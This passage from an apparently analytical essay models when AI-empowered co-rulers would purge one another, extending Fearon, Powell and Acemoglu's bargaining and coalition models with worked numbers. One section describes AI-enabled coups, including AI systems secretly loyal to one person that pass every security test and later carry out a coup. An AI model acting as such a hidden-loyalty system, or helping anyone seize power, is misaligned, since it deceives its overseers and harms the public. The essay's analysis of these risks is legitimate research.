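Suppose f is 0.15. If ruler 2 strikes tonight, ruler 1 wins with probability 0.25. If ruler 2 holds back, ruler 1 can strike tomorrow and win with probability 0.55. Holding back therefore lets ruler 1 gain 0.30 in its probability of winning, as much as it gained from a year of AI growth in the earlier example of a preventive strike. The advantage of surprise, 2f, takes the place of the power shift Δ, so the preventive condition Δ(1 − d) > d becomes 2f(1 − d) > d.

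Both formulas apply to very patient rulers. Such patience is a strong assumption when the power shift takes a year, but a mild one when chances to strike are only a day apart, since hardly anyone values tomorrow's revenue much less than today's.

The two kinds of purge also differ in which ruler the shift in power can favour. The shift behind a preemptive purge comes from waiting and can favour either ruler. If ruler 1 holds back tonight, for example, ruler 2 gains the chance to surprise it. A preventive purge responds to the growth of ruler 1's AI, which favours only ruler 1.

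Both kinds of shift count against the same surplus, so rulers who could keep the peace under either one alone may be unable to under both. Neither Fearon nor Powell works out this combination, but Powell's arithmetic extends to it easily. With d = 0.2, patient rulers can keep the peace if ruler 1's chance of winning will rise by 0.20 and surprise gives no advantage, or if f is 0.05 and the odds will not change.

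Now suppose that both are true. By surprising ruler 1 this year, ruler 2 can secure an expected (0.6 + 0.05) × 0.8 = 0.52 of each year's revenue. By surprising ruler 2 next year, ruler 1 could also secure (0.6 + 0.05) × 0.8 = 0.52. No division can give both of them that much, so ruler 2 strikes. The combined condition is

(Δ + 2f)(1 − d) > d.

An adviser who studied only the growth of ruler 1's systems, or only the danger of surprise, would wrongly conclude that the rulers were safe.

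### How prevention leads to preemption

A rising ruler has little reason to want a fight now, but it may still start one. The sequence would run as follows.

1. Forecasts show that ruler 1 is pulling ahead, which gives ruler 2 a reason to strike before it is too late.
2. Ruler 1 understands this. It would much rather wait, because its chances are improving and a fight today would be on the worst terms it expects to face.
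3. Ruler 1 can wait only if ruler 2 lets it. If ruler 2 is going to strike anyway, ruler 1 will have to fight at today's odds, and all it can still choose is whether to have surprise on its side. It now has a preemptive motive.
4. Ruler 2 realises that ruler 1 may strike first. It had planned to act at some point this year, once it was well prepared, but now it has to act before ruler 1 does.
5. Ruler 1 foresees this too, and has even less time to decide.

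The purge may therefore come long before the forecasts alone would require it, and the ruler who would gain the most by waiting may carry it out.

Striking first is the better choice for ruler 1 only if it thinks an attack is likely enough. Extending Powell's numbers again, suppose f is 0.05 and ruler 1's chance of winning an open fight will rise from 0.4 to 0.6. If it gets through the year safely, it can expect at least 0.52 of each year's revenue from then on. Striking first would bring it 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36, and waiting until ruler 2 attacks would bring it 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28. Ruler 1 therefore does better by striking first if it thinks an attack is more than two-thirds likely. With f at 0.15, the threshold falls to 40 percent.

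In general, a patient ruler 1 should strike first if it thinks the probability of an attack is above

Δ/(Δ + 2f).

If surprise gives no advantage, this threshold equals 1, and ruler 1 never gains by striking first. The threshold rises when ruler 1's capabilities grow faster, because ruler 1 has more to gain by waiting. But that growth also gives ruler 2 a stronger reason to attack, so ruler 1 may be no less likely to strike.

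The last steps resemble an older idea about nuclear war. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether a small initial chance of attack could grow because each side fears that the other will attack out of fear. Fearon notes that Powell, in a 1989 article, argued that no such spiral occurs between rational opponents. Van Evera, in *Military Power and the Causes of War*, finds that such spirals have almost never happened. He suggests that states seldom see themselves as threats, and so seldom expect others to fear them.

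These objections have less force here. Schelling's spiral grows out of mutual suspicion, whereas ruler 2 has a reason to strike even if certain that ruler 1 will never attack. Ruler 1 has also seen the forecasts and, having come to power in a coup, probably knows that colleagues can be dangerous. Talking would not solve the problem either. Fearon points out that it should work when neither side wants to attack unless the other is about to, but ruler 2 wants to attack regardless, and an honest conversation would only confirm this.

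The advantage of surprise also gives the rulers a reason to stop talking honestly. Van Evera argues that states hoping to strike first hide their grievances and their strength, as China did before it attacked American forces in Korea in 1950. If ruler 2 suddenly stops complaining about ruler 1's growth, ruler 1 cannot tell whether ruler 2 has accepted the situation or is planning an arrest. Ruler 1 also stops hearing complaints that might have persuaded it to offer more.

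There is little historical evidence for the whole sequence. Levy notes that most case studies of preventive war focus on the declining side, and he lists as an open question whether rising states consider preempting an attack on them. Rising states do sometimes fear such an attack. Before 1914, German leaders worried that Britain would destroy their growing fleet, as it had attacked Denmark's in 1807, but they did not attack the British fleet first.

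The outbreak of war in 1914 is a closer match. Van Evera classes Germany's motive against Russia as preventive and Russia's early steps towards mobilisation as preemptive, so Russia, the rising power, was the one that hurried. But Levy asks why Russia confronted Germany instead of buying time until its army was ready. By the logic of step 2, it should have waited. Russia was also responding to Austria's threat to Serbia, so fear of a German preventive war cannot alone explain its haste.

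### Choosing a remedy

Both motives work through the same mechanism, but they are worth distinguishing mainly because they call for different remedies. Against preemption, Van Evera recommends openness that makes sneak attacks difficult, limits on weapons that reach their targets fast, and strong protection for the forces that a first strike would target. Co-rulers might post guards from all three services at every meeting, or keep backup command systems that no single raid could disable. These measures would give ruler 1 less reason to strike first, but ruler 2 would still be falling behind.

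Some measures against a preemptive purge could hasten a preventive one. Suppose ruler 1 announces that by spring nobody will be able to seize its data centres. Ruler 2 then has a new reason to act in winter, before its chances drop. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, lists hardening and concealing AI facilities among the ways to make an attack look unlikely to succeed. Finished defences may well deter ruler 2, but building them is dangerous if ruler 2 can see the work. Slowing ruler 1's growth weakens ruler 2's motive for a preventive purge but leaves the danger of a preemptive one, because either ruler could still arrest the other tonight.

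Historians can also use the distinction to decide what evidence to look for in a past case. Van Evera gives Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as an example of preemption, so a historian explaining it would look for evidence of what Israel's leaders believed Egypt was about to do. Levy counts Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as preventive, since its purpose was to stop Iraq from crossing the nuclear threshold. The relevant evidence there is what Israel's leaders believed Iraq would be able to do years later. For a purge, a historian would ask whether the plotters were worried about their colleague's plans for that week or about his position the following year.

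Writers on AI often blur preventive and preemptive motives. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, warned in September 2025 of a "pre-emptive war" before one state develops artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks a state that developed it alone would more likely than not gain such a decisive advantage that nobody could hold it to its earlier promises, so its rivals might fight to stop it. This argument is preventive, since it would hold even if a surprise attack gave no advantage. One reader replied that the chance of the state gaining such a decisive advantage was below 10 percent, which would weaken the case for war but leave the motive preventive. Burdette and Demelash call attacks of this sort preventive.

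Delaney's remedies fit his argument better than the label "pre-emptive" does. He considers credible commitments the most important way to reduce the danger. He also favours openness about AI capabilities, but warns that learning more about a rival's progress could make a state more worried. A reader who took the label literally might instead put protection against surprise first.

### Which motive matters more

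Fearon thinks preventive motives have been more common and more important than preemptive ones. He cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Taylor was contrasting preventive wars with wars of conquest, so his claim is weak evidence about preemption. Van Evera supports Fearon's view more directly, because he considers real first-strike advantages very rare, though he adds that leaders often believe in them and that this belief causes a lot of trouble.

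States may be a poor guide to co-rulers, because even a very successful surprise attack seldom destroys a whole state, whereas a co-ruler can lose everything in one arrest. If an arrest also does little damage, a small advantage from striking first makes every bargain unstable. With d = 0.02, the limit on 2f is just above 0.02. Rulers who were evenly matched in an open fight could then not trust each other if striking first raised either one's chance of winning from 50 to 52 percent.

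Taken literally, this would mean that almost no ruling group could last a month. Since many last far longer, either surprise is harder to achieve than it looks, or a purge harms the people who carry it out much more than the arrest alone would. AI could make surprise easier and replace the people whose loyalty a purge would put at risk. If so, preemption would matter more among co-rulers than it has among states, even where a preventive motive first set the co-rulers against each other.

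## Who would join a purge when there are three or more rulers

In the two-ruler calculations, ruler 2 could strike whenever doing so was to its advantage. In the council of three, it needs ruler 3's agreement, because the army's drones cannot defeat ruler 1's systems without help from the police. Ruler 3 will want to know what ruler 2 plans to do afterwards.

With three rulers, the earlier result that costly fighting always leaves some division that everyone prefers can also fail. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, shows that war can break out among three bargainers even if nobody hides information and nobody has a commitment problem. To see one way a third party can cause trouble, suppose that any two rulers can expel the third, that a purge destroys 20 percent of the total, and that the two who remain can bind themselves to share the other 0.80. Any pair that gets less than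 0.80 would then gain by expelling the third. Each ruler belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so the pairs' shares add up to 2 and average 0.67, which means that at least one pair gets less than 0.80 under any division. No division is safe unless a purge would destroy at least a third of the total.

This reasoning implies that three rulers should hardly ever last, but it assumes that two of them can trust each other just after betraying the third.

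### Why pairs break up and trios can last

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) drop that assumption in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. Everyone in their model has a fixed amount of power, which one can think of as guns, and a group's power is the sum of its members'. A group with more than half of the ruling coalition's power can expel the rest. The survivors may then split again, until no further expulsion occurs. Those expelled cannot return, and their power no longer counts. Those who remain divide the revenue by a set rule, for instance in proportion to power, and nobody can make a binding promise to divide it differently.

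The survivors of this process form a self-enforcing coalition, a ruling group in which any subgroup strong enough to expel the rest would not itself hold together afterwards. A single ruler is always self-enforcing, but a pair is self-enforcing only if the two are exactly equal in power. Otherwise the stronger has more than half of their combined power and does better alone. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore call pairs "generically" unstable.

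A group of three rulers can be stable because pairs are unstable. Suppose ruler 1 has a power of 5, ruler 2 has 4 and ruler 3 has 3. The total is 12, so no ruler has a majority alone, but any two together do.

- Rulers 2 and 3 could expel ruler 1. Ruler 2 would then hold 4 of the remaining 7 and would expel ruler 3.
- Rulers 1 and 3 could expel ruler 2. Ruler 1 would then hold 5 of 8 and would expel ruler 3.
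- Rulers 1 and 2 could expel ruler 3. Ruler 1 would then hold 5 of 9 and would expel ruler 2.

Every plot ends badly for its weaker member, who therefore refuses to join. With proportional shares, the three keep receiving 42, 33 and 25 percent of the revenue. In an earlier version of the paper, *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), the same economists deduce from the model, not from a count of actual juntas, that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

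Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under simple majority, a self-enforcing coalition stops being self-enforcing if it gains or loses any one member. To see why, suppose two separate self-enforcing groups merge. Barring a tie, one of them has more than half of the combined power. It can expel the other and will hold together afterwards, so the merged group isn't self-enforcing. One person alone counts as a self-enforcing group, so adding a person to a self-enforcing coalition always breaks it. Removing a person must break it too. If the remaining group were self-enforcing, the original coalition would have been that group plus one person, and so could not have been self-enforcing.

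If ruler 1 died of a heart attack, ruler 2 would turn on ruler 3 even if the two had never quarrelled. Acemoglu and colleagues interpret some of the purges in Stalin's Politburo this way.

### When ruler 1 outgrows the other two

The model holds everyone's power fixed, and the paper leaves repeated play with shocks to future research. Adding growth therefore extends the model.

Suppose ruler 1's power will rise from 5 to 8 within a year while the other two rulers' power stays the same. Ruler 1 will then hold 8 of the total 15 and can expel both colleagues without help. The coalition collapses only when ruler 1's power passes 7, the combined power of the other two. At 6, for example, ruler 1 would hold 6 of 13, still short of a majority, and every pair would still distrust each other.

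Rulers 2 and 3 expect ruler 1 to expel them, and for now they are strong enough together to prevent it. Ruler 2 is eager to try, because if it waits it gets a third of this year's revenue and then nothing, whereas a purge would leave it in sole command. But ruler 2 would expel ruler 3 immediately after the purge, so ruler 3 does better by refusing to help and collecting a quarter of this year's revenue before ruler 1 expels it. Ruler 2 can promise to spare ruler 3, but nobody could enforce that promise once ruler 1 is gone, so ruler 3 refuses and ruler 1 survives.

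This protection weakens once ruler 1 begins to grow. Before then, ruler 3 refuses to join a purge because refusing lets it keep a quarter of the revenue permanently. Afterwards, refusing gains it only one more year of revenue, and even a small chance that ruler 2 would spare it could outweigh that.

Suppose as before that the discount factor is 0.95 and that a purge destroys a fifth of all later revenue. If ruler 3 joins the purge and ruler 2 then spares it for good, ruler 3 gets 3/7 of the remaining revenue, worth about 6.9 years' revenue. If ruler 3 waits and a stronger ruler 1 spares it, it gets a quarter of this year's revenue plus 3/15 of the revenue from next year on, which is worth another 3.8 years' revenue. The table shows how likely ruler 2 must be to spare ruler 3 before ruler 3 does better by joining the purge.

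| Chance that ruler 1 would spare ruler 3 later | Chance of mercy from ruler 2 needed for ruler 3 to join |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 100% | 59% |

Ruler 3 is choosing between two rulers who may betray it, and its choice depends on which it trusts more. If everyone expects ruler 1 to be ruthless, ruler 3 will side with ruler 2 for almost any chance of being spared. If ruler 1 seems likely to keep its colleagues, ruler 3 must trust ruler 2 far more before joining it. These figures count only revenue. If ruler 3 cared only about survival, it would side with whichever ruler was more likely to spare it.

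Ruler 2 could also make itself less dangerous by scrapping a quarter of its drones, which would reduce its power to 3, equal to ruler 3's. Neither could then expel the other, and their combined 6 would still beat ruler 1's 5. Acemoglu and colleagues note that greater power can leave a person worse off, so members of a junta may want to give up some of their guns. Ruler 2 would gain an ally this way. But the bargain works only if the two are exactly equal, which real forces never are, and only if they make it before ruler 1 reaches 6.

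States in a similar position seem to have overcome their distrust fairly often. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, argues that when there are three great powers, the two weaker ones usually ally against the strongest, and that these systems are more warlike than those with two great powers or more than three. This counts against the idea that rulers 2 and 3 would hold back. However, a state that helps to defeat a common rival still has its own territory and army afterwards, and its ally would have to fight another war to take them, whereas ruler 3 might have only a few hours after the purge before ruler 2's drones arrived.

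### Adding a fourth and fifth ruler

The distrust that protects ruler 1 in a council of three may not protect it in a larger one, because the plotters may form a stable trio. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of four people with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The strongest can beat any two of the others but not all three. Those three can safely expel it because they would then be the stable trio from the previous example. None of them would side with the strongest instead, because it would soon become the dictator of any trio that included it.

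In another of their examples, five people have powers of 2, 10, 15, 20 and 21. The people with 2, 20 and 21 end up in charge. If the strongest person has 40 instead of 21, the people with 10, 15 and 20 rule instead. Acemoglu and colleagues are comparing two fixed situations, but a ruler whose AI jumped from 21 to 40 before anyone reacted would face the second one. That ruler would be too strong for anyone to want as a partner and too weak to beat the other four, who have 47 between them. With 48, the ruler could expel them all. A ruler who expects to pass through this range has good reason to do so quickly or in secret.

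A member can also gain by stopping before reaching the range, or by retreating from it. Suppose the person with 10 in the group of four destroys enough forces to fall to 4.5. The weakest stable trio with a majority is now 3, 4 and 4.5, and its members prefer it because each gets a larger share among weaker partners. They expel the person with 5, and the former strongest member collects 39 percent of the revenue instead of nothing. This works only if the others can see that the forces are gone and will stay gone, which is much harder to show for software than for tanks.

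The ruler who refuses to join a plot need not be the weakest. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a group with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 is self-enforcing. The first four have 22 between them and could expel the person with 20, but the trio of 3, 4 and 5 could then expel the person with 10. The second most powerful member therefore refuses to join, which protects the most powerful one. If the strongest ruler's AI were about to raise that ruler's power from 20 to 23, more than the other four combined, the plot would depend on whether the trio could reassure the person with 10 that it wouldn't expel them next.

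The plots discussed so far needed every plotter. When any one of several rulers could stop ruler 1 by raising the alarm, each would prefer that someone else take the risk. Suppose the ruler who raises the alarm loses 30 percent of what each of them gains if ruler 1 is stopped. If only one ruler could raise the alarm, that ruler would always do so. With two who cannot coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which each stays silent 30 percent of the time, so nobody acts in 9 percent of cases. With five, each stays silent about 74 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to 22 percent. If the loss is a fraction c of the gain and n rulers could raise the alarm, the chance that nobody acts is c raised to the power n/(n − 1).

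The record of coup attempts since 1946 is consistent with such free-riding. Soldiers have attempted fewer coups where the ruling party was strong, and party leaders have attempted fewer where the army was strong. But soldiers may also hold back because they fear the party would side with the leader, which would produce the same pattern. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that a regime's members can have little influence over a dictator if they lack cohesion, even where power-sharing is widespread.

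More rulers may therefore make a purge easier, by giving the plotters a stable group to belong to afterward, or harder, by letting each plotter wait for someone else to act. Krainin and Wiseman's (2016) *War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* models countries whose strength changes over time and also finds that the number of countries has no consistent effect on war. In the model, very patient countries always end up fighting, and the war spreads. Less patient countries can sustain peace more easily when they are equally strong or when something preserves the inequalities between them. Neither condition holds in a council where one member's capabilities grow faster than the others'.

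### When a bare majority is not enough

Defenders often have an advantage, such as fortified buildings or AI systems that shut intruders out of a network. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this by requiring attackers to have more than a share α of the group's power, where α is at least one half. At α = 0.6, attackers need more than 1.5 times the power of those they want to expel, and at α = 0.75 they need more than three times the power.

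A higher requirement can make a ruler less safe, because it helps pairs hold together, and a pair that can trust each other can safely expel the third. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the trio of 3, 4 and 5 is not self-enforcing when α lies between 4/7 and 7/12. In that narrow range, rulers 2 and 3 can together expel ruler 1, and ruler 2 cannot then expel ruler 3. To find the outcome, they pick the weakest group that is both strong enough and self-enforcing. Applying this rule to every value of α gives the following results.

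| Share of total power that attackers must exceed | Rulers who remain | Ruler they expel |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55.6% | All three | Nobody |
| 55.6% to 57.1% | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 57.1% to 58.3% | 2 and 3 | 1 |
| 58.3% to 62.5% | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 62.5% to 66.7% | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 66.7% to 75% | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| Above 75% | All three | Nobody |

Nobody could measure the advantage of defence precisely enough to tell which row a real council was in. A small change in security technology could therefore turn an ally into a target. Above 75 percent, no pair is strong enough to expel the third member, and a trio can lose a member without collapsing because neither of the remaining two can expel the other. The theorem about losing one member therefore depends on simple majority.

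Growth changes several of these rows. At the 60 percent threshold, rulers 1 and 2 would expel ruler 3, and ruler 2 would be safe as long as the balance stayed at 5 to 4. But once ruler 1 passed 6, it could expel ruler 2 too. If ruler 3 were still in the council, ruler 1 would have to pass 10.5 before it could expel the other two. Joining ruler 1 today would therefore remove ruler 2's protection, so ruler 2 should decline if it looks a year ahead.

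The model leaves out values of α below one half, where a smaller force could win by surprise. In that case, after a joint purge, ruler 3 might be able to arrest ruler 2 as easily as ruler 2 could arrest ruler 3. This would weaken both ruler 3's reason to refuse the purge and ruler 2's reason to be eager for it.

### Who gets the purged ruler's AI

In the model, the power of an expelled ruler disappears. This may be accurate if that power consists of personal loyalty, but data centres and drones remain after their owner's arrest. Ruler 1's systems account for 5 of the council's 12 units of power, more than either ruler 2 or ruler 3 has, so whoever takes them will dominate.

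If the army reaches the data centres first and keeps everything, ruler 2 ends up with 9 units and ruler 3 with 3. If the police get there first, ruler 3 has 8 and ruler 2 has 4. They end up equal only if ruler 2 takes 2 of the captured units and ruler 3 takes 3. Even if they agreed on this split in advance, it would be hard to carry out, since neither could be sure how much a captured system was worth or whether the other had kept a hidden copy.

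Copying could also help the two rulers. If both took a complete copy of the purged ruler's software and could run it equally well, they would have capabilities of 9 and 8. Ruler 2 would then hold 53 percent of the total, rather than the 57 percent it would hold if the systems disappeared. A slight advantage for defenders would be enough to keep the two from attacking each other. But they would still have to divide the chips that run the software, because chips can't be copied.

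Whichever partner controls ruler 1's self-improving systems after the purge also becomes the new rising ruler. The other partner then faces the same problem the purge was meant to solve, but with no third ruler to turn to. The partners could avoid this by destroying the systems, but that would increase the loss from the purge and make it less attractive, as in the two-ruler condition.

The scramble for the systems makes the partners more suspicious of each other, but it does not necessarily prevent the purge. In the original example, ruler 3 refuses to join because it knows that ruler 2 will be stronger afterwards. Suppose instead that each has an even chance of seizing the data centres and ending up in sole command. With the same discount factor and damage as before, joining is then worth 8 years' revenue to ruler 3, while waiting is worth a quarter of a year's if ruler 1 is ruthless. Both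 partners might therefore join the purge while planning to betray each other immediately afterwards. If both overestimate their chances of winning the race, they will be even more willing to join.

Ruler 2 might instead offer ruler 3 part of the captured systems in advance. *Frenemies* (Cuttner 2021) models a dictator who rewards one member of the elite for supporting a purge of another. The reward makes the supporter harder to purge later. Ruler 3 would therefore rather receive drones or computing power than money, because they help to enforce the promise, and ruler 2 would rather give money for the same reason.

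Cuttner also asks whom a dictator would target when attacking a more powerful rival brings a larger gain but is less likely to succeed. A dictator who is weak compared with two similarly powerful rivals attacks the weaker of the two. As the gap between the rivals grows, the weaker one becomes less worth attacking, and the dictator turns to the stronger. If ruler 2 reasoned the same way, it might begin by plotting against ruler 3 and switch to ruler 1 as ruler 1's AI pulled ahead. An alliance between rulers 2 and 3 might not deter ruler 1. Cuttner finds that coalitions among the elite can provoke more purge attempts, because defeating several rivals at once brings more power than defeating one.

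In 12 of the 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815, at least two members later fought each other, according to *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*. Such wars were more likely when power shifted within the coalition, but only if the defeated side was not too powerful. A strong defeated enemy can keep the winners together, because they still need each other against it. *Collective Deterrence* is about states, but its logic suggests that rulers 2 and 3 would be most dangerous to each other after a completely successful purge of ruler 1. If ruler 1 escaped abroad with part of its AI, the two would have a reason to stay allies.

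### Rulers who need each other's skills

Rulers may also spare a colleague because they cannot replace that colleague's skills. *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes*, by Shih, Zhang and Liu, models a dictator and a lieutenant with different skills, such as fighting foreign enemies and finding domestic ones. Crises of both kinds occur at random, and a severe one destroys the regime unless someone has enough of the right skill to deal with it. Nobody can tell how good a new lieutenant is until the first crisis, so replacing a proven one is risky. Even when the dictator and lieutenant are each strong enough to overthrow the other, both may hold back because they expect to need each other.

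The same skill makes the lieutenant dangerous. The lieutenant gains followers and inside knowledge with every crisis it resolves, and so a larger share of the regime's political resources. In the model, the dictator is certain to win a struggle up to some number of crises, and the lieutenant is certain to win two crises later. In between, neither side knows who is stronger, and Shih and colleagues find that this uncertainty can lead to a bloody fight. The regime may have lasting peace, purges, coups or civil war, depending on how often crises occur.

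This kind of dependence may protect ruler 1 for a while. If its AI is the only thing that can stop foreign cyberattacks, rulers 2 and 3 have a reason to leave ruler 1 alone even as the AI grows more capable. But with each attack it stops, the AI gains more access to the government's networks, and more officials come to rely on it.

AI could also end such dependence by replacing the skills. Suppose ruler 1 could safely expel ruler 2 and take all the revenue, but only ruler 2 can handle a kind of crisis that has a 5 percent chance of occurring each year. Without ruler 2, the first such crisis ends the regime. At a discount factor of 0.95, sole rule is then worth about 10.3 years' revenue to ruler 1. If ruler 1's present share is 60 percent, sharing power is worth 12 years' revenue, so it keeps ruler 2. Now suppose an AI system can handle most of these crises, which cuts the annual risk of collapse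 without ruler 2 to 1 percent. Sole rule becomes worth about 16.8 years' revenue, and ruler 1 expels ruler 2. To keep its place, ruler 2 would have to accept about 16 percent of the revenue instead of 40. This calculation extends the reasoning of Shih and colleagues, whose model does not include AI.

AI that can do a co-ruler's job makes that co-ruler less safe under either colleague. A stronger ruler 1 would have less reason to keep ruler 3 as chief of police if its own systems could run the surveillance network. Ruler 2 would have just as little reason to keep ruler 3 after a joint purge, especially if it had captured those systems. Whether AI makes a purge of ruler 1 more likely depends on which colleague can do without ruler 3 first. If ruler 1 could do so before ruler 2, joining the purge would become ruler 3's better choice. If neither colleague would spare ruler 3, it would refuse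 to join and take its last year's revenue.

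## How fast AI could shift power from one ruler to another

So far we have assumed that AI raises ruler 1's chance of winning by 0.20 or 0.30 within a year, which is a strong assumption. If a purge destroys 20 percent of the total, patient rulers are certain to fight only over a shift above 0.25, and a shift of 0.25 would already turn an even match into odds of three to one. A better AI model can produce a shift that large only if ruler 1 has it while the others lack it, turns it into surveillance, cyberattacks or armed force, and gains an advantage from these in an actual purge. Ruler 1's lead can shrink or disappear at each of these steps.

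### Whose orders the AI follows

Better AI strengthens ruler 1, rather than the regime as a whole, only if ruler 1 controls it personally. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways one person or a very small group could gain such control. A head of state or military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI project could build systems secretly loyal to him, such as military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few senior people could keep the strongest capabilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking to themselves. The paper is about coups against governments, including democratic ones, but a ruler could use the same methods against a colleague.

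Without one of these methods, there may be no gap between the rulers. Suppose all three rent the same model from one company and get each new version on the same day. Ruler 1 may find more uses for it, and a ruler with more chips can run more copies, but fast improvement alone would not put anyone ahead, even if the model's capability doubled every month.

This protection lasts only as long as no ruler controls the company. If ruler 1 took over the company, that ruler could withhold the newest version from the others or cut off their access altogether. Ruler 1 could also have the company secretly train the model everyone uses to be loyal to ruler 1. Rulers 2 and 3 might then test their systems every week, find them exactly as good as ruler 1's, and still lose command of them during the purge. Rulers who share a supplier therefore have more reason to watch who controls it than to compare test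 scores.

### How far behind a ruler without access would fall

A ruler who loses access to the best models can fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The lag between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones gives a rough idea of how far behind that ruler would be.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, and the best overall, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights were released a month earlier. A ruler who depends on downloaded models thus gains ground only when a better one is released, and falls another day behind each day until the next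 release.

The research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports similar lags in general capability, of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag seems to be longer in hacking, which is closer to what a purge requires. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared the best open-weight model of October 2026 with earlier closed ones and found a lag of six to seven months. The British government's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

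These figures could be wrong for co-rulers in either direction. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a ruler who owned a leading laboratory might be further ahead than the public dates suggest. On the other hand, the company behind Kimi K3.1 Pro deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working cyberattacks before releasing it (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and a ruler who owned that company could keep the stronger version. Downloading a model also achieves little without the chips to run it. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro builds, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and needs a data centre.

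A ruler who lags can also be dangerous. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that an open-weight model produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. If ruler 1 is slow to install fixes on its network, ruler 2 may be able to break in with a model that is half a year out of date.

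If each ruler had a leading laboratory, the gaps would probably be smaller, but they could change quickly. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 on Epoch AI's capability index, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and just behind two models tied for first (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Less than three weeks later, it reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2's 8-point lead over Gemini equals the average gap between closed and open models that Epoch AI had measured in May, which corresponded to about four months of progress.

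### When a lag becomes a shift in power

A constant lag gives nobody a motive for a preventive purge, because neither ruler's odds of winning a fight change. If ruler 2 is always three months behind and both rulers' capabilities double every six months, ruler 1 is always about 1.4 times as capable as ruler 2.

The odds change if the lag grows, or if progress speeds up while the lag stays the same. With a lag of L months and a doubling time of D months, ruler 1 is 2^(L/D) times as capable as ruler 2. If the doubling time in the example falls from six months to three, ruler 1 goes from 1.4 times as capable as ruler 2 to twice as capable, though ruler 2 is still three months behind. Rulers should therefore care about the pace of AI progress as well as who is ahead.

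Recent evidence of faster AI progress comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI published this measure for 13 of its models, tested on the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

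A ruler with these models would not necessarily gain power seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write software and solve scientific problems. Broader indexes of capability have not departed from their earlier trend in the same way. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output.

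The acceleration may also be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the jump shows OpenAI catching up to where it could already have been. But even a single jump could matter for co-rulers, because a laboratory that fixed such a problem for ruler 1 alone would shift power suddenly, whether or not the new pace lasted.

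Rulers also can't count on better measurements. AI R&D-relevant model capabilities "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", according to the title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain what it meant. So even if Ruler 1 hid nothing, it might not know how fast it was rising.

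These measurements all describe companies and their models, so they don't show how much better a service with the stronger model would be at arresting the head of another service.

### From capability to a chance of winning

A better AI model strengthens some kinds of force sooner than others. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes problems where a correct answer has almost immediate effects, as with a new drug, from those where large numbers of people must change what they do. Surveillance is probably closer to the first kind, since ruler 1 could run a new model on recordings its service already collects. Cyberattacks can be almost as quick if ruler 1 has access to the target's network. Armed force is the slowest to improve because factories must first build the weapons.

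Suppose, for illustration, that rulers 1 and 2 start with equal AI capability, and that ruler 1's doubles every three months while ruler 2's doubles every six. After six months, ruler 1's capability has quadrupled and ruler 2's has doubled, so ruler 1 is twice as capable as ruler 2.

Economists who study conflict often assume that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the combined force. If force is proportional to capability, ruler 1's chance rises from 0.50 to 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67. If force goes with the square of capability, it rises to 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80. The first rise, of 0.17, is below the threshold of 0.25, and the second, of 0.30, is above it. In general, if ruler 1 is r times as capable and force goes with capability to the power m, ruler 1 wins with probability

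rᵐ/(rᵐ + 1).

The exponent m could exceed 1 if a slightly better model finds most of the flaws in a rival's defences while leaving few in its own side's. It could be below 1 if walls, guards and the number of drones decide most fights. Nobody has measured m. The table adds the case where m is one half and follows all three cases over time.

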